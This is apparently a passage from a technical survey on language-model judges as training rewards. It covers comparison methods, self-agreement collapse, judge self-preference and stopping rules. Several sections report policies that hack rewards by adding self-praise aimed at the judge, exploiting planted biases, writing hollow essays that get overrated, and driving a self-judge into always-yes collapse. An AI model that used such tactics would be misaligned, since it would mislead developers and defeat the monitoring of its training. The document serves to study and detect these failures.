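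Some methods need fewer judge calls than comparing every pair of outputs. *Writing-RL* (2025) compares each output with one good reference, so the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the size of the group. It also puts the policy's output second, where the judge's bias works against it. The comparisons stop being informative once the policy beats the reference every time. *RewardAnything* (2025) has the judge score the whole group in one call. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each output with two neighbours, picks a few front-runners, and then compares every output with each front-runner. For 20 outputs and three front-runners, that takes 74 comparisons instead of 190. The method is designed to find the best output, so it would probably rank the weaker ones less accurately.

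Comparisons aren't always better. They produced most of the gain in the fiction study but only a point or two in health advice. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) had models rate texts for qualities such as grandstanding. Marks cost less than comparisons there and tended to work better. The researchers avoided bunching by using the model's probabilities for all the possible marks, not just the mark it gave.

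### Give the judge more computation or tools

Kwok and colleagues also average the scores a judge considers possible, weighting each by its probability. Suppose a judge gives one output a 60% chance of deserving a seven and a 40% chance of deserving an eight, while for another output the chances are 90% and 10%. If the judge reported only the most likely score, both outputs would get a seven. The weighted averages are 7.4 and 7.1, and calculating them takes almost no extra computation.

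They tested this on AI agents' attempts at computer tasks, where the judge had to score a successful attempt above a failed one. A 20-level scale raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating each evaluation 16 times raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%, a small gain for 16 times the computation. Repetition averages out random errors, but if the judge has a fact wrong, it will probably make the same error each time. Combining three separate criteria gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with 75.2–76.4% for any one of them.

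Tools can correct that kind of error because they bring in new information. For example, in *Aligning Autoresearch*, an October 2026 paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues generated practice conversations for a coding assistant and decided which to keep by running candidate solutions against tests. Training raised the assistant's average score on their benchmarks from 21.0 to 34.0. When a language model compared the solutions with the known answer instead of running them, the average rose only to 25.0, less than a third of the gain.

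A judge of essays could use a search engine to open the cited studies, and a judge of research plans could recalculate the budget. This takes time for every output, and it improves only the parts of the judgement that depend on something the judge can look up or compute.

### Learn the reward from expert texts

The same paper offers a way to find criteria that nobody has thought to list. Li and colleagues removed one section from published computer-science papers and had models write a replacement of similar length. Model judges preferred the AI version to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. When the judges used ordinary AI-written rubrics, they preferred the AI version every time. Using either kind of judgment as a training reward would push a model away from expert writing.

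Their alternative treats the expert text as the better one and looks for rubrics that agree:

1. A model writes rubrics, and a judge uses them to score both expert texts and the policy's texts. Another model revises the instructions for writing rubrics to widen the experts' lead.
2. The policy trains on the resulting rubrics.
3. The process starts again with the new policy's texts, and stops when it can no longer find rubrics that favour the experts.

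The first rubrics listed each paper's claims and results, which favoured AI sections that crammed in the whole paper and penalised human authors for leaving things out on purpose. The revised rubrics rewarded sections for being selective and concise instead. In a test on only five held-out papers, the AI sections scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the human ones under the first rubrics, but about 2.8 points lower under the revised ones.

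One result suggests that a reward like this responds at least partly to quality, though it might also detect unrelated signs of human authorship. The human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers but only 0.37 for poorly written ones.

The team then trained a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-27B, with a much larger model as judge. A different judge, GPT-5.6, scored the results on a scale where the human text gets 10. On rubrics not used in training, the model's score for paper sections rose from 8.4 to 9.6. Its score for stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, higher than that of every frontier model tested. In blind comparisons, readers preferred the trained model's paper sections 16 to 2 and its stories 19 to 1. The readers were the researchers themselves, so this is encouraging but not conclusive.

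The method helped much less with Wikipedia articles, where the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6. The team suspects that the training judge was too weak. The method may also have been less suited to this task, because the model was given only a title and a heading and had to supply the facts itself.

Even the successful story reward missed an obvious problem with sentence length. The trained model's sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 17 in the human stories and 13 in the untrained model's. The researchers then added a small program that compared the model's stories with the human ones on features such as sentence length. The average fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

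The biggest practical difficulty is finding suitable texts. Good papers and novels are plentiful, and each contains its own context. Usable examples of expert advice are probably much scarcer, because a developer would need both the reply and everything the person had told the adviser.

Li and colleagues also tried training the rubric writer and the policy at the same time, again on stories. The score gap between human and model text collapsed. Once the reward can't distinguish the two, it can't improve the policy further, so the main method stops training at that point. Yet a fixed rubric from the earlier experiment gave these stories only 6.0, compared with 10 for the human originals. A closed gap therefore means that this particular reward can no longer detect differences, which can happen very early with a weak judge. Even with the learned rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B as a judge scored AI-written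 stories and Wikipedia sections above the human ones.

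## When the judge is no better than the model it trains

Li and colleagues used a much larger model to judge the one they were training. A developer training the strongest available model has no stronger model to use as a judge, and may have to let the model judge itself. The risk is that the reward only measures how closely an output matches what the model already prefers, a problem known as self-agreement. This can happen when the model votes on its own answers, when the judge shares the model's weights, or when the judge is a frozen copy of the model.

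### How a vote rewards agreement

If a question has a short final answer, the model being trained can attempt it many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model this way on maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. An attempt earned 1 if it gave the group's most common answer and 0 otherwise, so the training needed no answer key. The method relies on correct attempts agreeing with each other more often than incorrect ones do.

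Sometimes a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and a different wrong answer 20% of the time. Suppose each round of training squares these probabilities, then rescales them to add up to 100%. The squares are 0.2025, 0.1225 and 0.04, which add up to 0.365, so after one round the common wrong answer rises to 0.2025/0.365, or 55.5%.

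| | Common wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer | Chance that two attempts agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0.37 |
| After one round | 55.5% | 33.6% | 11.0% | 0.43 |
| After two rounds | 71.2% | 26.0% | 2.8% | 0.58 |

The last column is also the average reward if each answer's reward is the probability that another attempt would match it. This average rises by more than half while accuracy falls by a quarter. Most of the fall in accuracy happens in the second round, because in the first round most of the probability gained by the common wrong answer comes from the other wrong answer.

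If the right answer had started at 45%, the same arithmetic would have raised accuracy to 71.2%. Training on agreement therefore helps when the right answer already leads and hurts when a wrong one does. If questions didn't affect each other and the right answer led on 70 out of 100, the policy would eventually always answer those 70 correctly and get the other 30 wrong. It could have got the same 70 right before training by taking a vote among its answers.

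Voting with a 0-or-1 reward has the same end point. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show that, with a drift penalty of strength β, a fully optimized update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, one such update would raise the probability of the wrong answer in the example from 45% to 69%. They prove that an answer's probability approaches 100% if it keeps winning. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result.

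Luck also affects the early votes. With only three attempts at the example question, and ties broken at random, the right answer would win about 34% of the first votes. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *The Race Is Decided Early!* that when two answers start out close, a short period early in training determines which one takes over. They trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of 1,792 decided questions. Longer training is therefore very unlikely to restore a right answer that has lost.

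A developer can slow this down by rewarding rare answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves for a simplified model that encouraging variety without favouring any particular answer can keep the right answer among the attempts but can't correct a wrong majority. In a test on 500 maths problems, adding such a bonus to voting made the policy more likely to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts, but less likely to solve it in a single attempt. The extra right answers are useful only if something else can pick them out.

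### Early gains, then collapse

Voting can work very well for a while. Shafayat and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter maths model separately on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems from outside those sets. At its best, voting roughly doubled the original model's score whichever set they used, and on two of the sets it did as well as training with the real answers.

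On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, scores at first rose as fast as they did with real answers, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. By the end, the policy was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer, more or less regardless of the question. This strategy maximizes the reward because all the attempts agree.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model, trained on science questions, that answered "0" both when asked how to prepare a sugar solution and when asked for the maximum speed of a wheel. Its working contained the right result both times. The model could still solve the problems, but it had learned to report an answer that would be the same across all its attempts.

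He and colleagues compared voting on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, with 600 updates each. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and failed with 512 or more. Thorough tuning only delayed the failure, and even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

To see what happened on individual problems, they trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a reward for confidence instead of a vote. On 22, the model became surer of the answer it had preferred at the start. On the other three, its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

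One of their results seems to contradict this. They deliberately trained on 32 problems where almost all the initial votes were wrong, and scores on competition problems still improved. They attribute this to the policy becoming more decisive in general, which helps on any problem where the right answer is already the most common. A rising test score therefore doesn't show that the votes were right.

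*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies why training on votes can work nearly as well as training on real answers. As Hwang and colleagues summarise it, the wrong votes on different questions push the model in inconsistent directions and cancel out over a batch. This fits the early gains, but the errors can't cancel once the model starts to answer "0" to everything, because they then all push it the same way.

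Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, uses this idea to explain why the number of problems matters. All the problems share the model's weights, and some changes to the weights affect every answer in the same way, such as a general bias towards "0". With N problems, what the model learns about any one of them gets only 1/N of the training, while a shared bias gets a push from all of them. The more problems there are, the longer the model stays unsure of each answer, and the more time a shared bias has to grow. In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins at roughly

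N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · G)

problems, where δ is the size of the random nudge that starts the bias, λ is how strongly the shared weights affect each answer, and G is smaller when the policy starts out more confident. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter.

Ding tested the mechanism on a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and putting it back caused collapse again. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the formula isn't ready for practical use. Its predictions for the network ranked runs by their risk of collapse but underestimated how often they collapsed.

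### A judge that shares the policy's weights

Essays can't be put to this kind of vote, since no two are the same, but a model can write an essay and then grade it. If one set of weights does both jobs, the judge changes every time the policy does. The average reward can then rise for two reasons:

change in average reward = (old judge's average for new outputs − old judge's average for old outputs) + (new judge's average for new outputs − old judge's average for new outputs)

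The first bracket is the improvement in the outputs as scored by the old judge, and the second is the change in the judge. Suppose the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.80 over 100 steps, but the old judge would give the new outputs only 0.62. Then 0.02 of the increase comes from different outputs and 0.18 from a more lenient judge, but the developer's reward graph shows only the total.

When Command R7B checked its own responses against the checklists during training, it began answering yes to nearly every item, which Dash and colleagues call always-yes collapse. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, even though the measured reward improved. Good and bad responses then earned nearly the same reward, so the policy had nothing left to learn from.

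They give two reasons for the collapse. First, the judge starts with the policy's biases, so it is likely to be overconfident about the responses the policy produces most readily. Second, training rewards a higher score whether it comes from better responses or a more lenient judge, and leniency may be easier to learn.

Their remedies address both problems. They trained the judge on examples with known labels and on the policy's recent responses where repeated verdicts mostly agreed. They also took several verdicts on each item. If the verdicts on an item were split and the response as a whole had failed, they penalised the judge for saying yes to that item.

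| Training, 100 steps | IFEval |
|---|---|
| None | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, three verdicts per item, strong penalty | 74.8% |
| Labelled examples, three verdicts per item, weak penalty | 75.6% |
| Labelled examples and recent responses, three verdicts per item | 76.3% |
| Labelled examples and recent responses, eight verdicts per item | 77.0% |

The best version gained about three points, compared with more than eight after 200 steps with a separate 20-billion-parameter judge. These runs were only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed to 55.1%, so they don't show whether the remedies would have kept working for 400 steps. And the labelled examples came from outside the model, so the policy was no longer learning only from its own judgments.

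Training can stall even without such a collapse. Song and colleagues took four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and repeatedly trained each on those of its own maths answers that it had approved. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for the largest model as for the smallest.

Accuracy rose over those rounds, but when Song and colleagues gave the model many attempts at each problem, it became less likely to get at least one right. They suggest that the model misjudged some of its rare correct answers, so training removed them. The remaining answers were more alike, so the judge had fewer distinct answers to choose between.

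### What freezing the judge changes

A frozen copy of the policy can't become more lenient, but it keeps missing the errors it missed at the start. In the 45/35/20 example, if the frozen judge approves the common wrong answer and the right answer equally often but always rejects the other wrong answer, filtering by its verdicts removes the 20%. The right answer then rises from 35% to 35/80, or 43.75%, but the common wrong answer is still more frequent. Further filtering by this judge can't raise the right answer's share, because the judge can't tell the two remaining answers apart.

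Freezing the judge doesn't prevent self-agreement either. Suppose a frozen copy of the starting model scores each output by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that output. In the formula for ideal training with a drift penalty, β = 1 then squares every starting probability, which gives exactly the first round in the table of answers. A weaker penalty, β = 1/3, gives the second round. Mittal and colleagues used this kind of reward for probable outputs, and it eventually ruined their model's maths. Whether the policy learns anything from a frozen copy therefore depends on what else goes into the copy's score.

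Judging may use a different operation from writing. He et al. tested this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Making 24 from 2, 5 and 14 takes some trial and error, but anyone can check that 2 × 5 + 14 = 24. He et al. trained models on 4,000 puzzles using the models' own verdicts on their solutions. The verdicts became less accurate around training step 200, then recovered, while the share of puzzles solved kept rising. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions, that share rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

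This is encouraging, but checking a sum requires little opinion. Even on this task, a version of the model without the instruction training learned with one wording of the grading prompt but not with another.

Comparing two stories is also a different task from writing one, which may be why a frozen copy of the model worked as the judge in the fiction study. A judge reads finished stories, so it can notice that one contradicts itself halfway through, while a writer choosing the next sentence can't yet see the whole story. The judge has this advantage even if it knows no more about stories than the writer, but it would lose it if the writer checked its own drafts just as carefully before submitting them.

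The other possibility is that the judge has information the policy lacks, such as the rubrics and reference solutions in the study of research plans. This helps only if the information is new to the policy and the judge can use it. When Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the untrained policy as the judge, with checklists from a much stronger model, the IFEval score stayed at 73.8%. Those checklists mostly broke down requirements that the policy could already read in the prompt. The separate 20-billion-parameter judge did much better with the same checklists, so the main obstacle was the frozen copy's limited ability to judge.

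### Agreement without an answer

In open-ended work, self-agreement would make a policy's writing increasingly uniform in style. Suppose that 45% of its essays on free buses open with a weary commuter at a bus stop, 35% with the main claim and 20% with a surprising figure. If the judge prefers the most common opening as strongly as in the earlier table, 71% of the essays will open at the bus stop after two rounds.

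In maths, a model's most common answer is often right, which is why voting works. A writer has much less reason to think that the most common opening is the best one, since readers may have tired of seeing it so often. Writing also has no answer key to show that something is going wrong. Each essay may be good on its own, and a reader would notice the repetition only after reading twenty.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested how far judges favour what is familiar to them by having four families of open models judge each other's answers to general requests. Each judge saw answers from a smaller model in its own family and from models in the other three, but never its own. For each family's answers, the study compared the support from that family's judge with the average support from the other three judges. Comparing judges on the same family's answers avoids mistaking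 better writing for favouritism. Gemma's answers, for example, got 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9% from the other three.

Judges from all four model families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. This preference didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues allowed for people's opinions of the same answers. Most of it seems to come from familiarity. Each word of their own family's text was about twice as predictable to the judges as other text, and allowing for predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%. The judges were 2024 models, and they were inconsistent, picking a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

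Newer evidence from medicine supports this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside models ranked them. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias. The judges seem to rank a certain kind of answer higher, whether or not they are told which model wrote it.

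Some of the earlier evidence that models favor their own answers was weaker than it looked. A model that can't answer a question may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, so it may pick its own bad answer by accident. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four experiments from 2024 and 2025 with a control that replaced the judge's own bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

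In one of these experiments, on general requests, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters gave its own answer a 37.6% chance of being better when it was actually worse. It gave other models' worse answers almost as high a chance, so its bias toward its own answers was only 4.9 points. That bias grew with model size within the same family, to 9.2 points at 14 billion parameters and 11.9 at 32 billion. Self-preference is therefore real but often smaller than reported, and developers can't assume that a more capable judge will be free of it.

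When a judge compares eight essays by the same policy, the judge's preference for its own family's writing has no direct effect, because it raises all eight scores by a similar amount. The larger risk is that the judge also prefers predictable text within the group and gives the most typical essay the highest score. Awuni and colleagues' result makes this plausible, but they compared text from different models, and nobody in these studies measured this preference among one policy's drafts. The family preference does matter directly when a developer uses the same judge to compare the trained policy with another model.

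### How many human labels a judge can save

A developer who no longer trusts the judge for training might still use it to measure progress, with a few human labels to correct its errors. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

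The correction works by having the judge score a very large number of outputs while people score a small sample of the same ones. The sample shows how far the judge's average is off, and the developer subtracts the error. If n human labels would give a certain precision without a judge, then with unlimited judge scores the number needed is

n · (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. A correlation of 0.5 reduces 1,000 labels to 750. Dorner and colleagues prove that when scores are simply right or wrong and the judge is no better than the model, ρ² can't exceed 1/2, so the developer still needs at least 500. Their experiments usually showed smaller savings. Only strong judges of much weaker models did better than half.

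They also show that an uncorrected judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. Models A and B both get those 70 right, and of the remaining 30, A gets 10 right and B gets 20. B is better, with 90 correct answers to A's 80. But the judge marks a model wrong whenever it correctly answers a question the judge missed, so A scores 90 and B scores 80. A policy trained on this judge's answers would lose reward for becoming more accurate than the judge.

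The bound applies to measuring a model's average quality, so it doesn't rule out training with a weak judge. A judge that measures the overall quality of essays poorly can still pick the better of two. But the bound does apply to checking whether the training worked. Once a policy is better than the frozen copy that trained it, the copy can't replace most of the human readers needed for that check.

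### Three tests during training

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with less human input, warns that a model in training and its judge may adapt to each other while the model's performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. The reward rises whether or not performance improves, so developers can't use it to detect the problem. They can look for it in three other ways.

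A developer can check whether the judge is changing by **re-scoring old outputs**. Before training, the developer saves a few hundred outputs, including some that people have marked as bad, and has the current judge score them at every checkpoint (a saved version of the model). The outputs don't change, so any consistent change in their scores comes from the judge. The difference between good and bad outputs matters more than the average. If good ones go from 0.80 to 0.85 and bad ones from 0.40 to 0.80, the judge has almost stopped distinguishing them. This test is for judges that share the policy's weights or that the developer updates between rounds, because a frozen judge will pass it however bad it is. With voting, the developer can instead count how many unrelated questions get the same final answer.

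A second judge from another model family can help show whether an improvement is specific to the training judge. Both judges compare the current policy's outputs with the starting model's, in both orders. If the training judge picks the new outputs 75% of the time and the outside judge only 52%, most of the apparent improvement is probably specific to the training judge. Agreement between the two is less informative, since both may favor long answers. The outside judge should not be used in training, or the policy will be optimized for its biases as well.

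The developer should re-measure the gap at each checkpoint, using fresh outputs from the current policy and new human labels, because a judge that could rank the policy's early essays may be unable to rank its later ones. If the gap is close to zero, the developer should look at the outputs and the scores separately. If people find the essays equally good, the judge has no better essay to select, and training should stop or move to harder prompts. If people see differences but the judge gives every essay the same mark, asking it to compare essays may help. If the judge's marks vary but are unrelated to people's preferences, the developer needs to replace the judge or give it information it lacks.

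## How a fixed judge fails under training, and how to detect it

The policy keeps changing during training while the judge stays fixed. By the end, the judge may be scoring essays quite unlike the ones the developer tested it on. Training also favors essays that get high scores, even when those scores are undeserved.

### How a good judge becomes a bad reward

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, break a judge's score into three parts:

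judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

A judge is biased when it rewards features that don't make an output better, such as extra length or a confident tone. Early in training, the essays in a group differ a lot in quality, so the highest scores mostly go to better essays and the policy improves. As the policy stops making obvious mistakes, its essays become more alike in quality, and bias accounts for more of the remaining differences in score. An essay with an overrated feature then tends to beat the rest of its group, and the update makes that feature more common in the next batch.

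Over-optimisation is training past the point at which a higher score no longer means better output. The classic account is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), which uses a separate "gold" model in place of human judgment. The gold score rises and then falls as training continues, according to the summary in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

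An invented example shows why testing the judge before training may not reveal the problem. Of every 1,000 essays a policy writes on free buses, 700 are plain and deserve five out of ten, 299 are good and deserve seven, and the judge scores all of these correctly. The last essay has little substance but includes an assurance that all the evidence has been weighed. It deserves three, but the judge gives it nine. Suppose each stage of training makes an essay ten times as likely, relative to another, for every two points higher the judge scores it.

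| Stage | Plain | Good | Hollow | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 18.5% | 78.9% | 2.6% | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 73.6% | 24.6% | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 23.0% | 76.9% | 8.5 | 3.9 |

A developer who tested this judge on 100 essays before training would have a 90% chance of seeing no hollow ones, and would then conclude that the judge makes no mistakes. The gap measured before training is real, and the first stage does improve the essays, but the measurement covers only what the policy writes at the start. Making the hollow essay rarer would delay the decline without preventing it. If it appeared once in a million essays, it would still come to dominate, but three stages later than it does here.

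Wang and colleagues planted a weakness in a training reward to test how long it could stay hidden. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on a larger judge's rubric scores, plus a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature (particular words, a phrase of blessing, a set format or self-praise). In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. The exploitation began between step 68 (blessings in health answers) and step 478 (self-praise in an instruction-following test). It began earlier when, at the start of training, good answers were more likely than bad ones to contain the feature, probably because training on quality then made the feature more common too.

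The planted biases were artificial, so these step numbers won't carry over to other judges. Still, a judge that has worked well for 400 steps can fail soon afterwards, and the failure can make the model worse. The model that learned to praise itself in health answers fell from 42.8 on HealthBench before training to 36.1 after it. Without the planted bias, training raised the score to 47.4.

### Two training curves

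In Goel and colleagues' study of research plans, the frozen judge's scores rose throughout training. Claude 4 Sonnet graded plans against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in the reward. They also rose at first, then began to diverge from the judge's after about step 120.

Goel and colleagues also tracked performance on each general guideline separately. At the start, the most common fault was a lack of specific detail. Both graders rated the plans as increasingly specific until about step 140, after which only the training judge's scores kept improving. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the training judge to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 100.

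Stopping at step 100 avoided the general divergence but not the rising cost that the training judge had wrongly scored as efficiency, since the experts already found the plans from that step less feasible. A stopping rule based on one overall score can therefore miss a particular fault that is getting worse. The experts never saw later plans, so the evidence that those were worse overall comes only from Claude.

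*Rubric Curriculum RL* describes a different failure. In one experiment, the researchers trained several models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence or character development. Each model improved steadily on its own criterion, but overall story quality rose until about step 100 and then declined.

The judge may have been right that the plots improved, while the stories got worse in ways the reward didn't cover. A second judge that also scored only plot would then have agreed with the first and not detected the decline.

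Scoring stories against a whole fixed rubric didn't solve the problem. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the original model didn't consistently improve. Entropy fell to 73% of its starting value. The stories repeated more phrases, and a few contained stray words in other languages. The reward and win rate also depend on model judgments.

### What to watch, and what each sign can miss

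Length is the easiest sign to track, since judges tend to favour long answers, but it may be only a symptom. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether length explained the poor health answers by training another version with half the length limit. Its answers were 42% shorter but scored only 27.1 for appropriateness, compared with 26.0 for the long answers and 54.1 before training. In the study of research plans, anyone tracking length alone would have missed much of the problem, because plans were limited to 750 words and superfluous detail can replace useful text within that limit.

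Developers can measure repetition and falling diversity by tracking entropy, counting repeated phrases, or checking how many answers to unrelated prompts share the same headings. When Yang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on science rubrics, its answers eventually consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the length limit. Measures based on wording can miss repeated content, such as the same plot told in different words across twenty stories. They can also raise false alarms, because a policy's output also becomes more predictable when it stops making spelling mistakes.

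Some policies learn to praise their own work to the judge. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained a model to predict how a computer system would respond to an AI agent's actions. The model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a check that searches answers for claims of correctness, then has a judge regrade the flagged answers and quote supporting text. The search finds only the kinds of phrases that someone listed. A check early in training may also find nothing, because self-praise took hold only after at least 460 steps in the experiments with planted biases.

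Tied scores are another warning sign. After 600 steps of one training run in *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers got full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between them. Ties don't show whether the answers are excellent or the judge is too easy to satisfy. A judge that must pick a winner from every pair can't produce ties, so this warning sign won't appear.

The most informative sign is a widening gap between the scores from the training judge and those from a held-out judge, which plays no part in the reward. Every 20 training steps, Yang and colleagues had two judges grade answers to health questions that were not in the training set. The score from the held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The score from the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points.

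Growth in the gap between the two judges' scores matters more than its size, because one judge may be stricter than the other. A constant difference in strictness can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. The test can still mislead if the held-out judge's errors change as the policy's style changes, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

How much a held-out judge detects also depends on which model it is and what it is asked. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge detected a smaller loss of quality than an outside judge did. A held-out judge that uses the training rubric will also miss whatever the rubric leaves out. For this reason, the strong judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reversed their preference when they judged without the rubric.

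### An audit routine

As a first check, before training, a developer can edit ordinary outputs into kinds the policy rarely writes and see how the judge's scores change. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with 300 health cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore lose its key advice, gain a medical term and score higher. This test would also expose the judge in the bus example, if the developer thought to write a hollow essay.

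During training, a held-out judge from another model family should compare the current policy's outputs with those from an earlier checkpoint. It should use prompts from outside the training set, see each pair in both orders, and judge overall quality without the rubric. It is reasonable to run this check every 20 to 50 steps. In one set of health runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, so a first check at step 100 would have been late. Yang and colleagues' held-out judge cost at least 20 times as much per word as the training judge, but they needed it only for these occasional checks.

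Comparing early and late outputs also helps. Wang and colleagues found that monitors that examined each training step separately missed the exploitation in three of six runs. An AI agent that compared outputs across training found it in all six, and its estimates of when the exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps.

At checkpoints fixed in advance, people should compare outputs without knowing which version of the policy wrote them. They should compare the current checkpoint with the best earlier one, because a policy can still beat the original model long after it has started to get worse. If p is the current checkpoint's true win rate, the number of comparisons needed is roughly

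n ≈ [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two checkpoints are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a win rate of 60%, the bracket is (0.98 + 0.41)/0.1, or about 13.9, and its square is about 194. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detection.

| True win rate | Comparisons for an 80% chance of detection | For a 90% chance |
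|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 |

About 200 comparisons are therefore enough to tell 60% from 50%, and the current checkpoint would have to win about 115 of them. Each comparison should use a different prompt. Having three readers judge the same 67 pairs provides less evidence than judging 200 separate pairs, because one unusually good or bad output affects three verdicts. Repeated checks also raise the chance of at least one false alarm, to about 23% over five independent checks. Limiting the chance of a false alarm to 1% per check raises the number of comparisons needed from about 200 to about 290.

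The developer should write down the stopping rule before training starts. Win rates vary by chance, so a checkpoint picked afterwards will tend to be a lucky one. A workable rule is to pause at each scheduled human comparison, or sooner if the held-out judge's score falls at three checks in a row while the training judge's score rises. People then compare the current checkpoint with the best earlier one 200 times, and the developer returns to the earlier one unless the current one wins at least 115.

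This rule is cautious. If the current checkpoint's true win rate were 55%, the developer would wrongly reject it about three times in four. That error rate seems reasonable for medical advice, but a developer training a model on fiction might continue unless the current checkpoint clearly loses. Developers can't safely reuse a stopping point from another task, because the reward that made health answers less appropriate raised the corresponding score for writing by 16 points.

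### Getting more from a few human labels

Two methods from 2026 help when human labels are scarce. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects a subset of outputs for people to label. Several other models first score every output. The method then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one where the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its level on the full set.

With between 5 and 50 labels, this method reduced the average error in estimates of the judge's reliability by 18.7%. However, it beat a random subset in only 54% of individual trials, and in only about half of the trials with 50 labels. It is therefore most useful when a developer can collect very few labels.

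Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate how often a model's outputs fail. They use a small set of outputs with both human and judge labels, and a large set with only the judge's. Their method builds on the relationship

share the judge flags = c + (d − c) × θ

where θ is the true share of flawed outputs, d is the share of flawed outputs that the judge flags, and c is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags. Suppose the human labels show that d is 80% and c is 10%, and the judge flags 31% of another 5,000 essays. Then θ is (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 30%. Shen and colleagues estimate all three numbers together and keep c and d within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Treating the judge's confident and unsure verdicts separately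 reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

Both sets of outputs must come from the same model, so a developer needs fresh human labels for each check. Suppose the policy has learned during training to make errors that the judge misses, and 60% of its essays are now flawed. The judge flags only 30% of the flawed essays and still flags 10% of the sound ones, so it flags 22% of all essays. Using the old values of c and d, the developer would estimate that 17% of the essays are flawed. The estimate has almost halved even though the share of flawed essays has doubled.

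### When no stronger judge exists

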